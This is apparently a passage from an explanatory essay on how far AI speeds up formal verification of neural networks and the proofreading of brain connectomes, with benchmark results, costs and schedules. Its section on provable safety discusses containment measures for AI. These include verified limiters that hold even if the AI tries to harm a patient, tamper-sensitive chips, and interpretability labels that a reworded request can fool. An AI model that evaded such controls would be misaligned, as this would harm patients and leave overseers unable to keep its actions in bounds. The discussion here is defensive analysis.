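In larger networks, the gaps between the neurons and the straight lines add up, and the final bound may be too loose to prove anything. The verifier then splits the problem into cases. If it splits the example at x = 0, one neuron outputs zero in each half, and even the simplest method proves that y is at most 1. But every neuron that could be either on or off may need its own split, so n such neurons can produce 2^n cases, which is about a million for 20 neurons and more than 10^90 for 300. Verifiers save time by dropping a case as soon as its bounds settle the question, but they can't always avoid this growth.

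### The size of the networks

A yearly competition tests what these methods can verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest results, for thirteen tools. Each test specifies a network, a set of inputs, a property of the outputs and a time limit. The tool must prove the property or find an input that violates it. The table lists five of the benchmarks. A transformer is the type of network behind language models.

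| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | The drone is stable within a region |
| Classifier for sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | Paraphrases of a sentence get the right label |
| Collision-avoidance adviser for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | The advice follows ten safety rules |
| Small transformer for photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to the pixels don't change the label |
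| Large photograph classifier, VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one or more pixels don't change the label |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tests in the main track, or 94%. This high rate partly reflects the choice of tests. For example, the transformer benchmark uses deliberately shallow and narrow networks that label only about 60% of photographs correctly.

Leading AI companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, an openly available language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the transformers in the competition.

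The properties are also much narrower than safety. A proof that small changes to one photograph don't affect its label doesn't cover other photographs. In the chatbot benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that takes them as input. The benchmark's designers generated paraphrases of each sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting numbers, so a paraphrase they didn't generate may fall outside it.

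Faster verifiers would not fix an unreliable network. One benchmark includes networks trained to resist small changes to photographs. For one of these networks, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that 35% of test photographs would keep their correct label after any change of up to 8/255 in pixel brightness. The network mislabeled another 43% before any change, and it could be fooled by such a change to nearly all the rest. The verifier ran out of time on only about 1% of the photographs.

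These proofs are also less trustworthy than Lean proofs, because the competition doesn't yet require tools to produce proofs that an independent program can check. The fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope to require checkable proofs eventually. Rounding also makes the proofs less reliable, because a verifier may use exact numbers while the real network uses rounded ones. An input very close to a property's limit can therefore violate the property on one computer and satisfy it on another.

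AI has already made verifiers quicker to build. Wehbe and Bak created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It settled 3,108 tests, 98% as many as the winner, whose developers have published a series of papers on its methods. But Bak is a specialist in the field, and nobody measured how long he would have needed without AI. Vibecheck also mostly combines known techniques, and it handled networks about the same size as its rivals did.

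### Language models

The number of possible inputs to a language model grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 inputs of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try a number of inputs proportional to the total. Practical verification therefore needs a restricted set of inputs with a regular structure, such as forms that follow a fixed grammar.

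Another idea is to limit how much a model's output can change when its input changes slightly. The same paper argues that this approach is poorly suited to language models. The limit applies to distances between the numbers that represent words, while the desired properties concern the words themselves. The bounds also loosen with every layer, and a strict limit would stop the model from focusing sharply on the few words that matter.

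Verifiers can at least examine parts of a language model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied individual layers of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Researchers often interpret a layer through a simpler stand-in network whose active "features" have readable labels, but these labels can be misleading. In one example, a minor rewording of a request about growing a pathogen changed its active features to ones about workplace culture. A safety auditor who relied on the labels would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

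Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound how far a stand-in can differ from the real layer across a whole region of inputs, rather than for one sentence at a time. Retraining a stand-in with the verifier in mind reduced the bound by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20 when the wording changed. This is partly due to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word 21% of the time when a single word was replaced with a synonym.

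They could not yet verify the whole model. They propose to verify each block of layers separately and then join the proofs, but this works only if every output of one block falls within the range verified for the next. For layer 6, the verified range was about five times too small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a related method that tries to prove that an observation about a transformer's internals on one input holds for all nearby inputs.

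### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Understanding how a network works may let researchers write a much shorter proof about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this on one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers.

Suppose such a network receives four numbers from 0 to 63. A brute-force proof of its accuracy would run it on all 16.8 million combinations. But perhaps the network works by attending most to the largest number and copying it to the output. A proof based on this explanation could concentrate on the 4,096 possible pairs of numbers, checking that the larger one in each pair gets more attention. The proof must also bound the effect of everything the explanation leaves out.

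*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) sets out the general method. Researchers turn their explanation of a network into a program that reads the network's parameters and computes a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. A good explanation gives a high minimum with little computation. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is bad, though the minimum is then too low to be useful, so nobody has to trust the explanation, just as nobody has to trust the person who wrote a Lean proof.

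The difficulty comes from the terms that the explanation leaves out. Suppose there are 100 of them, and each could shift the output by 0.1 in either direction. If their signs are random, most cancel and the total shift is typically about 1. A worst-case proof has to allow for a shift of 10, in case they all push the same way. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of errors as a key obstacle. They suggest that future work might estimate the typical case instead, but that would no longer provide a guarantee.

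Researchers later applied the method to modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, and to some related algebraic operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) extends the method to crosscoders, stand-in networks that share features across several layers. According to the paper, the main barrier to applying it to larger models is the difficulty of writing the proofs, which people had done by hand.

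AI might remove that barrier, since agents now write millions of lines of Lean. But the leftover errors will remain until someone finds better explanations or trains networks with simpler inner workings. Compact proofs also establish accuracy on tasks with a known right answer, but most requests to a general AI system have none.

### Certificates that are easier to check than to find

Networks that control machines allow a different approach. For example, a controller might keep a room near a target temperature. Every minute it halves the error, while drafts and sunshine can shift the temperature by up to 1 degree in either direction. The error must never exceed 5 degrees.

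Nobody can check every future minute separately. But if the error is at most 4 degrees now, it is at most 4/2 + 1 = 3 degrees a minute later. An error that starts within 4 degrees therefore stays within 4 degrees forever. This bound works like a loop invariant in a software proof.

The safe region for a drone or a robot has a shape too complicated to guess. A second neural network, called a neural certificate, can learn the shape and give each state of the machine a score that marks it as inside or outside the region. Finding a good certificate may take a lot of training and many failures, but a verifier only has to check that every state inside the region is safe and that no single step leads out of it. AI can therefore search for a certificate without anyone having to trust the search.

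The competition includes certificates for nine control tasks. Unlike the proofs about photographs, these certificates must hold for every state in the allowed range, which is much closer to a real safety guarantee. But the machines are simple, and only two to six numbers describe their state. A grid with 100 values per number has 10,000 points for two numbers and a trillion for six. Verifiers are much more efficient than checking every point, but the task still gets harder very quickly as the number of variables grows.

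The drone benchmark shows another limitation. To make the mathematics easier, its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network that imitates them. A successful proof shows that the imitation is stable, but whether the real drone is stable depends on how closely the imitation matches it.

### When the world model is wrong

Every proof about the physical world depends on a model of that world. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures from bugs in the onboard software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce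 the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

Dickson doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats from AI. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simplified cell of about 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point, comparing the request for such a proof to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

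A model also needs data about the situation it describes. Dickson points to a Google project that spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. If a guarantee required a detailed model of a person's mind, the provable-safety program would have to wait for the same data as the brain-emulation program.

One reply to Dickson's post accuses him of attacking a stronger proposal than supporters had made. Proving that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating the human body. The correction is fair, but the narrower guarantee doesn't cover pathogens that nobody has listed.

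Supporters can also use a model that is cautious rather than exact. To prove that a car stops in time, an engineer needs only an upper limit on how slippery the road is, not the exact value. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a model of this kind for human behavior, in the form of a set of possible behaviors. Such a model works well when the limits are narrow. But people might do so many different things with an AI system's advice that a model covering all of them might allow almost any outcome, and the verifier could then prove very little.

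AI helps scientists make predictions about the world. AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, takes minutes to predict protein shapes that laboratories might have taken months to determine. But AlphaFold is a neural network, and its confidence scores are estimates rather than proven bounds. If a verifier used such a system as its world model, someone would have to establish how often the system is wrong.

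Checking that a model is accurate usually means comparing it with reality, which can take a long time. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that its model of how patients respond to insulin fails on fewer than one patient-day in 10,000. Even if the model never fails during testing, the company needs about 30,000 independent patient-days of data. With 100 patients, that takes 300 days. Days from the same patient aren't fully independent, so the company would need even more data. Enrolling more patients would shorten the trial, and AI could analyze the results immediately, but better proof tools would not speed up data collection.

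Social systems are harder still, because people change their behavior once they know about the AI system. Dickson considers a guarantee that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation. The recipient could post the answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the model's builders would not know whose minds to describe.

### Disagreement about harm

Even a perfect model of the world would only predict the outcomes of an AI system's actions. Someone would still have to decide which outcomes count as harm. Dickson uses misinformation as an example here too. A genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people. Some people would want the specification to forbid this, while others would regard the ban as censorship.

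In the previous section, the person who made an ambiguous programming request could clarify it, but no single person can settle what counts as harm. A vaccine researcher may need part of the same virus that a biosecurity official wants blocked on every DNA synthesizer. People can also disagree about the numbers in a specification. If a company screens 10 million orders a year, a proven risk of at most one in a million per order still allows an average of up to ten harmful orders a year, and whether that is acceptable can't be settled by proof.

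Researchers often avoid the question by using examples instead of a definition. One of the two datasets behind the chatbot benchmark covers medical questions that could lead to harmful advice. The benchmark's designers reduced its labels to two classes to simplify verification. A proof about the classifier then guarantees that its output matches those labels, even if doctors or patients would disagree with them.

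AI could help people discover such disagreements sooner by comparing definitions of harm, the way Sosso and colleagues' agents compared software specifications. People could then argue about specific cases instead of vague words. Settling the argument would still take negotiation, a vote or a court decision, and there is no evidence that AI has made any of these much faster.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's case

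In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people can control very powerful AI without understanding it. They propose that AI find the proofs and people check them with simple, trusted programs. Even a superintelligent system could not get a correct checker to accept a false theorem.

They also hope to avoid some of the difficulty of verifying neural networks by letting a network learn a task, then using AI tools to convert what it learned into ordinary code with a proof. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark urged developers to stop assuming that they must deploy the network itself. He gave AI's success rates at writing verified code as 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and expected them to rise soon. They have probably risen, judging by how many of the CLEVER problems agents can now solve, but those problems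 involve small programs with written specifications. Nobody has a specification for everything a language model has learned, and the compact-proof experiments suggest that researchers can extract a complete explanation only from very small networks.

Their third proposal is to surround a complex system with simple, verified components. Examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. Sensors could erase a device's secret keys if someone tampered with it.

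An AI system could control an insulin pump through a small verified program that limits the release of insulin to 2 units an hour. A proof that the program enforces this limit holds however complicated the AI is, even if the AI is trying to harm the patient. DARPA's helicopter experiment supports this approach, since attackers who controlled one part of the computer could not reach the rest.

The method works only for limits that a simple program can enforce. The pump's program can count units of insulin, but it can't determine whether 2 units are too many for a patient who has skipped lunch. If the AI system gives advice instead, the program would have to predict how people will act on each sentence, which again raises the problems of modeling the world and defining harm.

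### Which objections have weakened

Dickson's first argument is that if it were practical to prove that drones can't crash or that synthesizers can't make smallpox, several such proofs would already exist, because they would be so valuable. Supporters reply that formal methods were rare because they were expensive, and that AI is now making them cheaper while also creating stronger attackers to defend against. For software, the evidence since 2024 favors the supporters. The work on Signal and CompCert suggests that the cost of expert labor, rather than some deeper obstacle, was a large part of why verified programs were rare. For physical systems, Dickson's argument is as strong as before, because the new proofs extend only as far as a model of the processor.

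He also predicts that major help from AI will arrive too late. In 2024 he accepted that AI would speed up theorem proving, but he expected it to help much less with modeling and specification. Experts had already spent millions of hours on the modeling problems, so he doubted that even human-level AI would solve them soon. The new proofs confirm his prediction about theorem proving but don't test his predictions about modeling and specification. AI has begun to help with software specifications, as the CLEVER audit showed, but it has not helped to a comparable degree with models of bodies or societies.

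Dickson also objects that, although anyone can recheck a mathematical proof, a customer can't easily tell whether a product, such as a DNA synthesizer, matches the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Proofs about binaries weaken this objection for software that people run themselves, because a user can compare the program file on a device with the verified file, byte for byte. They don't help someone who uses a chatbot over the internet and can't see what the server is running. For hardware, Dickson expects that people would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies might refuse. Tamper sensors could reduce the need for inspections, but someone would have to inspect the sensors first.

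Dickson's remaining objections, that complicated threats are too hard to model and that the necessary data don't exist, do not depend on how much work proofs take.

### Secure infrastructure and safe general AI

Much of this dispute comes from combining two aims. The modest aim is to protect important software and hardware, including the systems that contain AI agents. The strong aim is to guarantee that a general AI system won't have harmful effects on the world.

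Even the critics support verifying software. Dickson recommends more verification of code for power plants and water treatment. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also welcomes verified software, but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. This is partly because developers who used only verified tools would struggle to compete with those who built general AI.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) will spend £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is correct, including code on millions of Android devices, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes tools that would let large groups of AI agents produce verified software, but it still lists how to formally model more types of systems as an open research question.

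Faster proofs would affect the schedules for verified software and for guarantees about general AI very differently. If proofs made up 90% of a software project's schedule, roughly their share of the effort on seL4, a 50-fold speedup in proofs would make the whole project about 8.5 times faster. Nobody knows the share for a guarantee about general AI, but if it were 10%, the same speedup would shorten the schedule by less than a tenth.

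## Tracing neurons in brain images

Tracing neurons through microscope images is the part of brain emulation most like writing proofs. It requires an enormous amount of skilled labor, and software already does most of it. But no program can check the traces the way Lean's kernel checks proofs, so people still have to find and correct the software's mistakes. For a large brain, this takes more work than any other step in making the map.

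### From pictures to a wiring diagram

The first step is to align the images. Slices stretch and shift as technicians cut and photograph them, so software warps each picture until its cell outlines match those in the pictures above and below. In the male fruit fly project, whose map came out in September 2026, there were also small gaps between the blocks of tissue that researchers had cut. Michał Januszewski of Google Research explains in IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that a generative model made the tissue look as if the gaps weren't there. This makes the later steps easier, but the picture at each gap is then partly a guess.

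In the next step, segmentation, Google's flood-filling networks start from a single pixel and find all the others that belong to the same object (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Where the images are unclear, the networks split one neuron into many fragments. The male fly segmentation had about 90 million segments, according to *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025), while the finished map has about 166,000 neurons. Software joins two segments automatically if the match scores high enough, and people decide many of the doubtful cases.

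Other networks detect synapses and the direction the signal travels. The sending side contains a cluster of tiny round packets of chemical messenger. In the male fly, software predicted about 300 million synapses. The wiring diagram links the segments on either side of each synapse, so any segmentation error carries over into the diagram.

Proofreaders at the Janelia Research Campus, which led the male fly project, correct the segmentation in a fixed order. They first cut apart the major false merges, a step they call cleaving. The second step is focused proofreading, in which software shows them two segments and a place where these might join, and they accept or reject the match. The last step is orphan linking, in which they search for the neuron that a loose fragment belongs to. This is slower because they have to consider many places where the fragment might join.

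Proofreaders never attach every fragment, so even a "complete" connectome has loose pieces. They measure progress by the percentage of synapses whose sending and receiving sides both belong to identified neurons, and they work on the fragments with the most synapses first.

### What one false merge does

Suppose neurons A and B each receive signals from 1,000 cells and send signals to 1,000 others. Their branches touch at one point, and the software wrongly traces the two neurons as one. The map then assigns all 4,000 connections to a single nonexistent neuron with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs.

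That number understates the damage to the circuit. In the real brain, 1,000 × 1,000 routes run from an input to an output through A and as many through B, or 2 million in total. The merged cell has 2,000 × 2,000, or 4 million. Half of the merged cell's routes are false, and a simulation built from the map would send signals from A's inputs to B's outputs.

If the software had instead split A's axon (the long branch that carries its outgoing signals) halfway along, the map might have lost 500 of A's outputs but would not have gained any false ones. Splits are also usually quicker to repair. Huang and colleagues explain that developers therefore often tune segmentation software to avoid merges, even though this produces more splits.

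Merges can also build on each other. If they joined neurons at random, a large share of the brain would fuse into one object once there was more than one merge for every two neurons, by a standard result in graph theory. Real merges happen between neighbors, so the threshold would be different, but the danger is similar.

Good software makes few false merges. For *The songbird basal ganglia connectome*, an expert reviewed 500 automatically traced neurons of one type and found false merges in 6 of them, or 1.2%. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so the same rate would still leave 840,000 neurons with false merges. The rate would probably be higher in a whole brain, because longer branches give the software more places to make mistakes.

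Long axons are much harder to trace without error than short ones. If software makes one error per 5 millimeters of axon on average, at random places, it would trace about 37% of 5-millimeter axons without error, but only about one in 22,000 axons of 50 millimeters. With a tenth as many errors, those shares would rise to about 90% and 37%.

### The human effort so far

FlyWire, the project that mapped the brain of a female fruit fly, is the usual baseline. *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* (Gillet, Sayre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its proofreading took 33 person-years over about five calendar years. Hundreds of scientists and many more volunteers made about three million edits. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* estimates 44 person-years for the male fly, whose map also includes the counterpart of the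 spinal cord.

The usual estimate for a mouse comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, a report by the research charity Wellcome. The report says that proofreading the whole brain might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology available when it was published. The last column of the table assumes a person-year of 2,000 hours.

| Map | Neurons | Proofreading | Time per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
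| Female fly brain (FlyWire) | 140,000 | 33 person-years | 28 minutes |
| Male fly nervous system | 166,000 | 44 person-years | 32 minutes |
| Mouse brain (estimate) | 70 million | 100,000 person-years | 2.9 hours |

Wellcome's figure is about six times what you would get by scaling FlyWire's effort by the number of neurons. This is plausible because mammalian neurons are longer and have more complicated shapes. Cells that are small or easy to trace take much less time. In a map of the mouse retina, *Eyewire II* reports median editing times from 2 minutes for one type of cell to 41 minutes for another.

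All of these figures describe people correcting errors after AI software had done the first round of tracing. For the first complete brain map, the roundworm's, researchers did the tracing by hand. This took 16 years, according to *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026).

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the roundworm to about $100 in recent projects on larval zebrafish. AI contributed to this 165-fold drop, but so did faster microscopes and better handling of tissue. At $100 a neuron, a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion.

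### Automating the corrections

Huang and colleagues built Autoproof, a system that learns from decisions proofreaders have already made. They trained a network on 40,000 focused-proofreading decisions from the male fly and tested it on another 20,000. Proofreaders had accepted about 20% of the proposed joins in the test set.

Out of 1,000 proposals, then, about 200 are correct. About 180 of these are among the 200 that Autoproof rates highest. A proofreader who checks only those 200 finds 90% of the correct joins with 20% of the work, and because a person still approves each one, the network adds no errors of its own. This makes focused proofreading five times faster if the team is willing to miss the other 20 correct joins, but cleaving would take as long as before.

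In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues let Autoproof join fragments without a person approving each join. They ran it on about a million loose fragments that proofreaders had not examined, and it attached 200,000 of them to neurons. They chose a threshold at which they expected fewer than 3% of the joins, or 6,000, to be wrong. At 200 fragments a day, a person would have needed about four years to do the same work.

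As a result, the male fly project's map was more complete by 1.3 percentage points. The project didn't finish four person-years sooner, because nobody was going to examine those fragments by hand. Gustafson described the same kind of benefit from faster computers, which people use to do more work rather than to finish the same work earlier.

PATHFINDER, a system from Google and Janelia, reduces the number of errors that reach proofreaders. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, by Januszewski, Templier and colleagues, describes how the system divides the images into fragments, finds possible ways to assemble them and checks whether each resulting shape is plausible. Where an image is damaged, shape can show which fragments belong together. For example, an axon is more likely to continue straight across a gap at the same thickness than to turn sharply and become a thick branch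 of another cell.

The researchers tested PATHFINDER on all the axons in one volume of mouse cortex. It made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method. They calculate that proofreaders could therefore check tissue up to 84 times as fast as earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain had assumed.

That figure is a maximum, and it comes from a comparison with earlier estimates, not with a team that used older software on the same tissue. The volume was also a tiny part of one brain region, and axons elsewhere may be harder to trace.

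A later experiment by the same group allows a rough check of the 84-fold speedup. Januszewski and Rieger describe a generative model, MoGen, trained on 1,795 mouse axons to produce artificial ones that experts couldn't tell from real ones. When these made up 10% of PATHFINDER's training data, its error rate fell by 4.4%. They say this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the number of errors, the whole job would take about 3,600 person-years. That is a 28-fold reduction from Wellcome's 100,000, whereas an 84-fold speedup would leave about 1,200.

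Measured savings in people's time on specific tasks are smaller. *Probe-EM* (2026) tests a system that checks possible joins without training on the task, and reports 33.4% less manual proofreading time, a speedup of 1.5 times. The system addresses only splits, and it helps a person working in a standard viewer rather than providing a new way to segment the whole volume.

### Can general AI models proofread?

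All the systems described so far are specialized. If general-purpose models could do the same work, brain mapping would speed up whenever those models improved. In 2025, ConnectomeBench tested several language models on pictures of cell shapes. The better ones chose the right repair for a split 75% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but most of the models did poorly at recognizing merges.

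Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) followed it in June with *ConnectomeBench2*, a much larger set of 716,485 proofreading decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. They report that a single vision network they trained on these decisions matches human accuracy at correcting splits and identifying merges in all four species.

The "decisions" in the set include controls that software generated as well as corrections that people made. These controls, such as pairs of neighboring segments that belong to different cells, make up about 44% of the 401,170 samples in a smaller version of the set, according to the *ConnectomeBench2* page on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. The test portion of the full set has more than 22,000 merge-error cases for the mouse but only 60 for humans and 54 for zebrafish, so the claim about human tissue rests on little data.

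Checking a map of a real brain is also harder than a benchmark because errors are rare. Suppose a network recognizes 91% of false merges and 91% of correct places, and checks 10,000 places of which 100 contain a merge. It would find 91 of the merges but also raise 891 false alarms. A person would have to look at almost eleven places for every merge found, and nine merges would remain in the map. Deciding where to cut each merged cell is a separate task. Researchers were still working on it in November, when *ContactCut* (2026) proposed a new framework for correcting false merges.

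*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer general models in September on a balanced sample of mouse and fly cases from ConnectomeBench2, on which guessing would score 50%. The table gives the range of scores across both species and both kinds of error.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, no examples | 57% to 73% |
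| The same models with four examples | 62% to 76% |
| Three open models after training on the task | 75% to 93% |
| Three small specialist networks | 74% to 95% |

Without examples, the two commercial models scored close to chance at identifying mouse synapses. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly judged whether a marked spot was a synapse 45% of the time and Claude Opus 5 57%, compared with 95% or more for the specialist networks. Neither commercial model is its developer's newest, so these scores may already be out of date. But they show that progress in writing proofs and software has not automatically carried over to interpreting microscope images.

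General models may be more useful for new species. Li and colleagues trained open models and specialist networks only on mouse and fly tissue, then tested them on human and zebrafish tissue. For merges in human tissue, the best open model scored 77% and the best specialist network 67%. Both would leave a lot for people to check.

### Labeling cells with barcodes

Another approach is to make the images easier to trace by giving neurons different combinations of proteins. The nonprofit E11 Bio is developing a method for this called PRISM, which *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) describes. Researchers use genetic techniques to make each cell produce a random selection of protein tags. They then swell the tissue so that a light microscope can show fine detail, and image the tags a few at a time.

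Each neuron's combination acts as a barcode. If a branch disappears at a damaged spot, the software can look for the same barcode on the other side. If the barcode changes partway along a branch, the software has probably merged two cells.

A pilot study in the mouse hippocampus used 18 tags, each either present or absent, which allows 2^18 = 262,144 combinations, or barcodes. These are enough to distinguish most neighboring neurons but not to identify every neuron in the brain, since about 270 of the mouse's 70 million neurons would share each barcode on average. Using 27 tags would allow 134 million barcodes, more than the number of neurons. But because each cell gets a random combination, about 41% of neurons would still share a barcode with at least one other. Getting this below 1% would take 33 tags, or more if the combinations aren't equally likely.

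Payne, a developer of PRISM, predicted in December 2024 that it could produce a whole mouse connectome within five years, at no more than a hundredth of the cost of existing methods. The plan was to increase both the number of barcodes and the volume of tissue about tenfold every year. Payne acknowledged that the segmentation models needed much more work before they could remove the proofreading bottleneck.

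The method has a drawback for human emulation because living cells have to make the tags. It can't be applied to a brain preserved without them, so a person who wanted a barcoded brain would need genetic treatment of their neurons while alive.

### A schedule for the mouse brain

Payne also gives a timetable, adapted from the Wellcome report, for mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes. It has 5 years of imaging, 2 years of alignment and segmentation, and 7 to 15 years of proofreading. If the stages run one after another, the project takes 14 to 22 years.

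| Stage | Without PATHFINDER | With proofreading 84 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 5 years | 5 years |
| Alignment and segmentation | 2 years | 2 years |
| Proofreading | 7 to 15 years | 1 to 2 months |
| Total | 14 to 22 years | about 7 years |

The whole project becomes two to three times faster, which is consistent with Amdahl's law. With the 28-fold speedup implied by the MoGen result, proofreading takes three to six months and the total is still less than 8 years. Beyond that speedup, even perfect tracing software would hardly change the finishing date.

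The calculation assumes that the number of proofreaders stays the same, which is unlikely. Doing 100,000 person-years of work in 7 to 15 years takes 6,700 to 14,300 full-time people, and nobody would recruit and train that many for a job lasting two months. A team of 300, already about ten times the size of the male fly team, would need 4 years for 1,200 person-years of work and 12 years for 3,600. The whole project would then take 11 to 19 years, not much less than the original schedule, because managers would be using most of the speedup to hire fewer people.

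Overlapping the stages would save time. Janelia's proofreaders started on each part of the male fly as it became available. If a mouse project could overlap its stages perfectly, it would take only as long as its longest stage. Without PATHFINDER, that stage would be proofreading, which would take 7 to 15 years. If PATHFINDER made proofreading 84 times faster, the longest stage would be imaging, which would take a little over 5 years. Wellcome's goal of 10 to 15 years for a mouse connectome is within the range for overlapping stages.

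The effect on cost is larger, though the published figures are unreliable. Payne puts proofreading at $2 billion a year, which would come to $14 billion to $30 billion over 7 to 15 years, but gives a total of $7 billion to $21 billion. Wellcome's labor estimate of 100,000 person-years is a better starting point. At $100,000 per person-year, that labor would cost $10 billion. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* cites the same Wellcome report for a cost of $10 billion for the whole project.

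An 84-fold speedup would cut the $10 billion to about $120 million. With Payne's $300 million for imaging and $800 million for segmentation included, the project's total cost would fall from about $11.1 billion to $1.2 billion. The project would be nine times cheaper but only two to three times faster. The lower cost might still help it finish sooner, because a government or foundation is more likely to pay for a $1 billion project than an $11 billion one.

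Researchers have not finished tracing the neurons even in the cubic-millimeter pieces of mouse brain they have already imaged. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that proofreaders had made more than a million edits to one such piece by September 2024. Some neurons in that piece were still much less complete than others. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain wrote that verifying and annotating even a fruit fly brain takes years of human effort.

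### A human brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 1,230 times as many as a mouse brain. The table multiplies the mouse figures by 1,230, assuming the same microscopes and computers, and proofreading that is already 84 times faster. The mouse figure of a million terabytes is an estimate from *The mind of a mouse*, a proposal to map the whole mouse brain.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
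| Imaging | 5 years | about 6,000 years |
| Alignment and segmentation | 2 years | about 2,500 years |
| Proofreading | 1,200 person-years | 1.5 million person-years |
| Image data | 1 million terabytes | 1.2 billion terabytes |

Scaling by neuron count understates the imaging, segmentation and storage figures in the table, because microscopes also have to scan the tissue between cell bodies. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the human brain at about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. Scaling by volume instead would roughly double all three figures.

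Imaging and segmentation can run in parallel, so buying more machines would shorten the thousands of years they would otherwise take. With 1,230 times as many machines, these steps would take 7 years, as for the mouse, but would cost about $1.4 trillion at the same unit prices. Proofreading would add about $150 billion.

Another tenfold improvement in proofreading would still leave 150,000 person-years of work for a human brain, more than Wellcome estimated for a mouse brain without PATHFINDER. Bringing the job down to FlyWire's 33 person-years would take a speedup of about 44,000 times instead of ten. People could then inspect only a minute sample of neurons, and the software would have to trace nearly all the rest correctly by itself. These figures assume that a human neuron takes no longer to proofread than a mouse neuron, although the time per neuron rose about sixfold between fly and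 mouse.

Storage costs could make tracing mistakes permanent. Payne estimates that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, and expects that software will have to compress the data as it arrives. For a human brain, the cost would exceed $1 trillion. If a project discarded the original images to save money, researchers could not retrace them later with better software, and the brain would already be in slices.

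## From a wiring diagram to a working emulation

A team has to preserve and photograph a whole brain before anyone can trace its neurons. After the tracing, modelers have to estimate how each neuron responds to its inputs, turn the wiring diagram into equations, and check the running model against a living animal. AI has greatly sped up some of these stages and barely affected the speed of others. The best measurements of the early stages come from the map of the male fruit fly's nervous system, whose makers recorded how long most of the work took.

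### How long the male fly took

The project took roughly four years, from dissecting the fly to finishing the map, according to IBTimes Australia. Januszewski and Jain call the map the result of a decade-long partnership, but that decade is the whole time that Google and the Janelia Research Campus have worked together, including on earlier maps. Virtual Fly Brain's *The history of fruit fly connectomics at Janelia* (2026) goes back further, to the start of Janelia's fly program in 2008.

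| What is timed | Length |
|---|---|
| Janelia's program, from launch to the finished map in 2025 | 17 years |
| Partnership with Google | about 10 years |
| This fly, from dissection to finished map | about 4 years |
| Imaging | 13 months |
| Proofreading | 3 years |

The last two figures come from the project's October 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. They add up to about four years, although the two stages partly overlapped. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the final paper, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, in *Cell* eleven months later. The delay hardly affected other researchers because the map was already public.

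Mapping another fly with the same equipment would probably take about four years or less. A mouse would need faster microscopes, so the longer figures are a better guide for it. According to Virtual Fly Brain, Janelia spent nearly a decade getting its microscopes to run continuously for long enough to image a fly.

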